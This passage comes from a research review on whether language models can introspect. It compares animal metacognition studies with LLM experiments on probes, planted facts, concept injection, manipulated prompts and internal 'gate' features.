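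Ji-An and others had derived a second set of labels by training a linear probe to recognize the unethical actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical ratings before training the probe, so the resulting labels still depended on the model's activity but no longer on the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. This suggests that the models had been classifying the sentences, although an arbitrary pattern of activity might be hard to learn from examples even for a system with access to it.

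Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in work by Steinmetz Yalon and others on conflicting beliefs. In that work, a model that has learned Paris is the capital of France reads a prompt claiming the capital is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each belief was present in the model's activity, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from labeled examples. The classifiers received only two words from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign of the conflict.

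| Model and belief | Model's own predictions | Classifier given the subject and the false answer | Classifier given the true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, belief from training | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, belief from the prompt | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, belief from training | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, belief from the prompt | 42% | 50% | 48% |

These results show that success at these tasks is not evidence of privileged access. They do not prove that the models relied on the input, since a model could reach the same accuracy in another way. Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They also criticize experiments in which researchers inject activity directly into a model, where the input cannot reveal the answer.

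A classifier that sees only the question would be a sensible minimum check for opting out, but it may be too weak on factual questions. It can learn that the model under test often gets questions about numbers wrong, but it has too little knowledge to recognize that a particular medieval bishop is obscure. Another capable language model could recognize this without any information about the state of the model under test. If opting out beats the simple classifier but not the capable model, general knowledge about which facts are obscure remains a good explanation.

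### One question, two states of knowledge

In the 1998 experiment on lists, the monkeys saw the same pictures when they remembered them and when they did not. The equivalent for language models is to put the same question to two versions of a model that differ only in what they have learned. Planted facts make this possible, because the researcher can decide which version learns which fact:

1. Invent 1,000 facts and divide them at random into two sets, X and Y.
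2. Make two copies of an open-weight model. Fine-tune copy A on texts that state the facts in set X and copy B on texts that state those in set Y.
3. For the facts that a copy is not supposed to learn, include similar texts with the answers left out, so that the names are about equally familiar to both copies.
4. Put all 1,000 questions to both copies in identical fresh prompts that allow them to opt out. In separate prompts, require an answer, to confirm which facts each copy learned.

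The table shows invented opt-out rates for a model that follows what it knows and for one that follows the appearance of the question.

| Questions | Follows knowledge: copy A | Follows knowledge: copy B | Follows appearance: either copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X, taught to A | 20% | 75% | 48% |
| Set Y, taught to B | 75% | 20% | 48% |

A model that responds to how a question looks may decline some questions far more often than others, but both copies will tend to decline the same ones. If the model responds to whether it knows the answer, the copy that learned the answer to a given question will respond differently from the copy that did not. In the table, the difference is 55 percentage points.

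The researcher doesn't need to measure how hard any question looks, because each question looks the same to both copies. This holds even for cues nobody has thought of, which would bias a partial correlation and which an outside predictor could miss. Using two sets also corrects for differences in general caution. If fine-tuning made copy B 10 points more likely to opt out of everything, the difference would be 65 points on set X and 45 on set Y, which still averages 55.

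The same data can show how much a question's appearance affects whether a model declines it. If both copies often decline a question that one of them can answer, they are probably responding to something in the question itself. A model may well use both the question's appearance and its own knowledge, as the monkeys used both contrast and memory, and the researcher could then estimate the influence of each.

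The copies must differ as little as possible apart from the facts they learn. Texts that leave out an answer may be vaguer, for example, and a copy might then decline to answer because it associates a name with vague writing. The researcher could vary what the texts leave out and check whether the results change. Facts that a model learns in brief fine-tuning may also be easier or harder for it to monitor than facts it learned during its original training. Training two small models from scratch, with different documents removed for each, would avoid that problem but cost much more.

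Even a large difference between the copies would not rule out response competition, because learning a fact also strengthens one answer to the question. The difference would show that opting out depended on something inside the model that could not be inferred from the question alone, but opting out could still depend directly on the strength of the answer.

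## If a system passed every control, would that show second-order monitoring?

Passing every control would not show second-order monitoring, because a simple rule could pass them all. Suppose a system answers whenever its best answer is stronger than some fixed level and opts out otherwise, and that strong answers tend to be right. As long as its answers or memories differ in strength, the system can use this rule on unfamiliar tasks, without seeing the test, without immediate feedback, and on questions that look alike.

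Each control removes one class of cue, but no experimenter can remove memory strength as a cue, since a subject without a memory would have nothing to monitor. Passing every control would therefore show that opting out depends on an internal state, but not that the system represents that state as its own. Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters and who must provide the missing evidence.

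### From memory strength to self-knowledge

Carruthers explains how expecting to fail could lead a monkey to opt out. In his account, the monkey imagines pressing the key for "dense" before it acts. Its experience of the task makes success seem unlikely, which produces a bad feeling about pressing the key, so it does something else. The monkey represents only actions and their likely results.

A second task that occupies a monkey's attention harms its uncertainty responses more than its primary discriminations. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, takes this as a sign that the two kinds of judgment are largely distinct. Carruthers would expect the same result, because imagining an action takes up working memory, so the finding does not count against his account.

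Carruthers's account predicts that people who have difficulty representing mental states will still opt out adaptively if their working memory is intact, but that their stated judgments of uncertainty will match their performance less well. He says people with autism or schizophrenia often have this difficulty. When he wrote in 2014, he knew of no test of this prediction.

*From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes something similar in young children. In an experiment by Bernard and others, three-year-olds skipped trials adaptively on a visual task, and how well they did this did not correlate with how well they understood other people's false beliefs. Paulus and others tested three-and-a-half-year-olds on their memory for pairs of items. The children rated their confidence no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had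 forgotten, but they looked longer at the high-confidence end of the scale when they had remembered.

Proust concludes that metacognition need not represent mental states as mental states. A person trying to recall a name can be sensitive to how quickly candidates come to mind and how many do. From past successes and failures, the brain learns which of these signals accompany correct answers, and it turns them into a feeling of certainty or doubt that guides the next choice. The signals come from the process of remembering rather than from the name itself. Proust calls this procedural metacognition and considers it real monitoring, though it requires no concept of memory or knowledge.

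The results from children fit Proust's and Carruthers's accounts equally well, since both expect children to opt out adaptively without describing their own mental states. The two disagree about whether the feeling of doubt concerns an action that may fail or the mental activity that came before it, but opting out looks the same either way. If Proust is right, a system that passed every control could be metacognitive without any second-order representation.

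In 2008 Carruthers suggested a first-order account in which some animals have a gatekeeping mechanism. When two competing plans are nearly equal in strength, the mechanism holds back action and starts a search for information. Smith and colleagues reply that a mechanism that assesses the products of first-order thought in this way already fits the definition of metacognition. They also object to calling a faded memory a stimulus, because if every internal state were a stimulus, no behavior could count as monitoring, in monkeys or in people. That is a good objection to stretching the word "stimulus", but it doesn't settle what the gatekeeper represents, since the gatekeeper could compare the strengths of two plans without representing them as mental states.

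Crystal prefers to compare two hypotheses. The first is that the animal has working memory, executive control, associative learning and so on. The second is that it has all of these and metacognition as well. Passing a control favors the second hypothesis only if an animal without metacognition would have failed, but such an animal would pass if it followed the rule about answer strength. This is why Crystal and Foote ask for independent evidence of a secondary representation. They add that a complex task doesn't by itself require a complex explanation.

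Hampton's conclusion requires less evidence. In 2009 he judged that many demonstrations of metacognition required no access to private mental states. Ten years later, after he and his colleagues had found no support for six alternatives to memory monitoring, he wrote that some of the monkeys' metacognition appears to rest on introspection. Good controls can show that an animal used private information, which could convince Hampton without giving Crystal and Foote a reason to add metacognition to their list.

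### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues draw two conditions for tests of language models from this dispute. One is privileged access, which several earlier tests failed to establish because classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. The other is second-order computation, meaning the model's report must come from a representation of something about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

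Privileged access isn't enough, because a language model uses its internal activity for everything it does. When it judges that a film review is positive, it uses its internal representation of the review's tone, and nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the difference between using an internal state and representing it to the difference between ordinary and reflective computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for instance by adding them. A reflective program can also get descriptions of those values, such as their data types, and act on the descriptions. The second condition is that a language model at least sometimes represents its own states in this further way.

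Accurate reports alone can't establish second-order monitoring. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's internal activity exceeds a certain size. The rule would have privileged access to that activity and could be very reliable, but it would not monitor the model, just as a thermostat does not monitor itself.

An experiment by Plunkett and others (2025) has been described as the most carefully controlled positive result so far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between apartments. Each person's choices depended on five features, with randomly chosen weights that never appeared in the training text. In separate prompts, the models then stated how much each feature mattered. Their statements correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50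 for GPT-4o mini. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights.

The random weights rule out general knowledge about what people like. But the fine-tuning may have stored facts about the preferences, which the model could look up as it looks up the capital of France. It would have privileged access to those facts without observing any decision as it happened. Opting out could work the same way if training had taught a model that it is bad at questions about medieval bishops.

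The two conditions are meant to test the strong claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states. If Carruthers is right that people know their own minds largely by interpreting themselves, a model without this capacity might be like people in that respect.

### Injected thoughts and manipulated prompts

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test. It uses a concept vector, a list of numbers made by recording a model's internal activity as it reads about a concept, such as bread, and subtracting its average activity for other concepts. Adding the vector to the model's activity during an unrelated prompt pushes the model toward the concept without changing any text. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts this way and asked whether it detected one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026)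 recounts that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of injected trials, with almost no false alarms.

This meets the condition of privileged access, because the prompt contains no sign of the injection. But every trial was either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model could have succeeded by merely detecting that something was unusual.

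Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials on which they manipulated the prompt but left the model's activity alone. They placed a long series of instructions before the question, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every reply. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights), Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. They first allowed two possible reports, an injection or nothing, and then added a third, a manipulated prompt. The table gives results for two of the models.

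| What the researchers did | Gemma, two options: reports an injection | Llama 70B, three options: reports an injection | Llama 70B: reports a manipulated prompt | Llama 70B: reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 12% | 22% | 66% |
| Injected a concept | 11% | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 49% | 17% | 28% | 55% |

With two options, Gemma looked good by Lindsey's standard because it had no false alarms on untouched trials and detected some injections. But it reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt was manipulated as when there was an injection. With three options, Llama 70B labeled injections correctly about as often as it mistook them for manipulated prompts. When the instructions were worded differently, it performed near chance and favored the answer "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B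 never detected an injection when it had two options.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes are compatible with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. That seems right, but the failures are harder to interpret. Llama 70B reported that nothing had happened on 55% of the trials with manipulated prompts, although anyone who read those prompts would notice the manipulation at once, so it may have had trouble with the task itself. A general detector of irregularity doesn't fit its answers very well either, because the model reported some manipulation on 45% of the trials with manipulated prompts and on 34% of untouched ones.

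The injection method may also have made the two manipulations hard to tell apart. The team searched for the settings at which each model detected injections best, and for Llama 70B the best layer was an early one. Activity there is still close to the model's representation of the words, so an injection may resemble a change of text more than it would at a later layer.

The experiment provides little evidence about much larger models. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has access to it. Macar and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, detected injections more often than Gemma 3 27B, with no false alarms under several wordings. But they didn't include manipulated prompts, and a better alarm would produce the same improvement as a better monitor. Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach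 models to distinguish the two manipulations, but they add that such a model still would not have met their second condition.

In one reply, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues treat detecting an anomaly as a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't come from text the model has already written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

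Researchers showed three small models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". On average, the models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When the researchers replaced a word in the list with the concept's name instead of injecting the concept, the models named its position on at most 11% of trials. Injections of the same size in random directions also produced hardly any correct reports.

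Zou and colleagues argue that a general anomaly detector would have responded to the random directions. But the comparison is uneven, because they screened the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best and didn't screen the random directions. The replaced words are also a weaker control than the manipulated prompts, because one more unrelated word in a list of unrelated words isn't unusual in the way that a demand to talk constantly about bread is.

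### Confidence in the brain

If two mechanisms produce the same behavior, evidence about the system's internal workings may distinguish them. Kepecs and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sort mixtures of two odors by which odor was stronger. Before the rats learned whether they were right, many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that closely followed a model of confidence. Their firing differed between right and wrong choices about the same mixture, so it wasn't a fixed reaction to the odor. When the reward was delayed, the rats waited longer on trials where the model predicted more confidence.

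This is good evidence of a confidence signal that an observer couldn't work out from the odors. But in the model, the rat's choice depends on which side of the category boundary it perceived the mixture to be, and its confidence depends on how far from the boundary the mixture seemed. Both come from the same first-order impression, so the neurons could be relaying a signal from the primary process to whatever controls waiting. The team points out that simple operations are enough to compute confidence.

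In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (Miyamoto et al., 2017), macaques judged whether they had seen a picture before, then showed how confident they were. Brain scans linked confidence about older memories to one area of the prefrontal cortex and confidence about recent ones to another. Temporarily shutting down either area made the corresponding confidence judgments worse without affecting recognition.

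The monkeys' confidence therefore depended on brain tissue that wasn't necessary for recognition. Singh and colleagues treat this kind of separation as a practical sign of second-order processing, though not as its definition. The experiment counts against the idea that confidence is just the primary process at work. It doesn't rule out Carruthers's account, because a system that estimates the risk of a bet from the strength of a memory could also occupy its own brain area. Damage there would impair betting but not memory, even though the system represented only bets and their likely results.

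### Gates in language models

For language models, Singh and colleagues suggest three further signs that an internal feature represents the model's own processing. First, a feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Second, other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example when deciding whether to hedge. Third, it should track what it supposedly represents rather than a cue that usually accompanies it. A detector of interventions should therefore not respond to unusually strong activity that no intervention caused.

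Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B. They found two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that one can measure and change separately:

- Evidence carriers respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones.
- Gates promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

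When the researchers returned the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from an injected trial into a normal one made the model report an injection up to 25% of the time. The mechanism is also more than a general push toward saying "Yes". For 23% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, moving the activity from the first concept toward the second and moving it the opposite way both led to detection. A push along a single line toward "Yes" could have worked in only one direction.

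The gates partly show the first sign, since many different injections suppress the same ones. The evidence that they represent the model's state is weaker. Many of them are active just before or during negative answers to questions in general, so they may represent "answer no" rather than "nothing has altered my activity". If so, the arrangement is much like the response-strength model of the rats, in which a default response occurs unless something else overcomes it, although the language model's default is to deny an injection and the rats' was to decline a test. Running the manipulated prompts of Singh and colleagues through the same language model would show whether those prompts also suppress the gates. If they did, the gates would be responding to irregularity in general.

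Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their smaller models. One group of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, affected whether the model reported an injection. A later group of one or two heads affected which position it named. When the researchers gave the two groups activity from injections at different positions, the model named the later group's position on about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's position on 3% to 5%. When they returned the first group to its normal activity, the model often answered "none" even though the later heads still had information about the position.

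The team considers this indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, because the injection isn't translated straight into an answer. But ordinary perception has the same division. Hampton describes monkeys that could indicate where an image had appeared even when they failed to report that it had appeared. Separate mechanisms for detecting that something is present and for locating it are therefore compatible with a purely first-order process that here takes the model's activity as its input instead of a screen.

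Training strongly affects these reports. Before post-training, Gemma reported injections about as often on normal trials as on injected ones. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after a stage of post-training that compares preferred replies with rejected ones. Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests. With a weaker injection than before, this raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. Much of the apparent inability to notice injections may therefore be a learned reluctance to report them.

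Researchers can also train models to detect injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models much smaller than Claude, and one with 32 billion weights learned to detect 95.5% of injections without false alarms. Singh and colleagues exclude such models from their test because the training may install a mechanism for this one task. A trained detector could be very accurate without second-order monitoring.

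The injection studies don't show that a model uses the same mechanism when it doesn't know an answer. Macar and colleagues call injection a highly artificial setting and leave open whether the mechanism serves other kinds of self-report. Kumaran and colleagues' intervention changed how often Gemma abstained, which is closer to opting out, but response competition could also explain that result.
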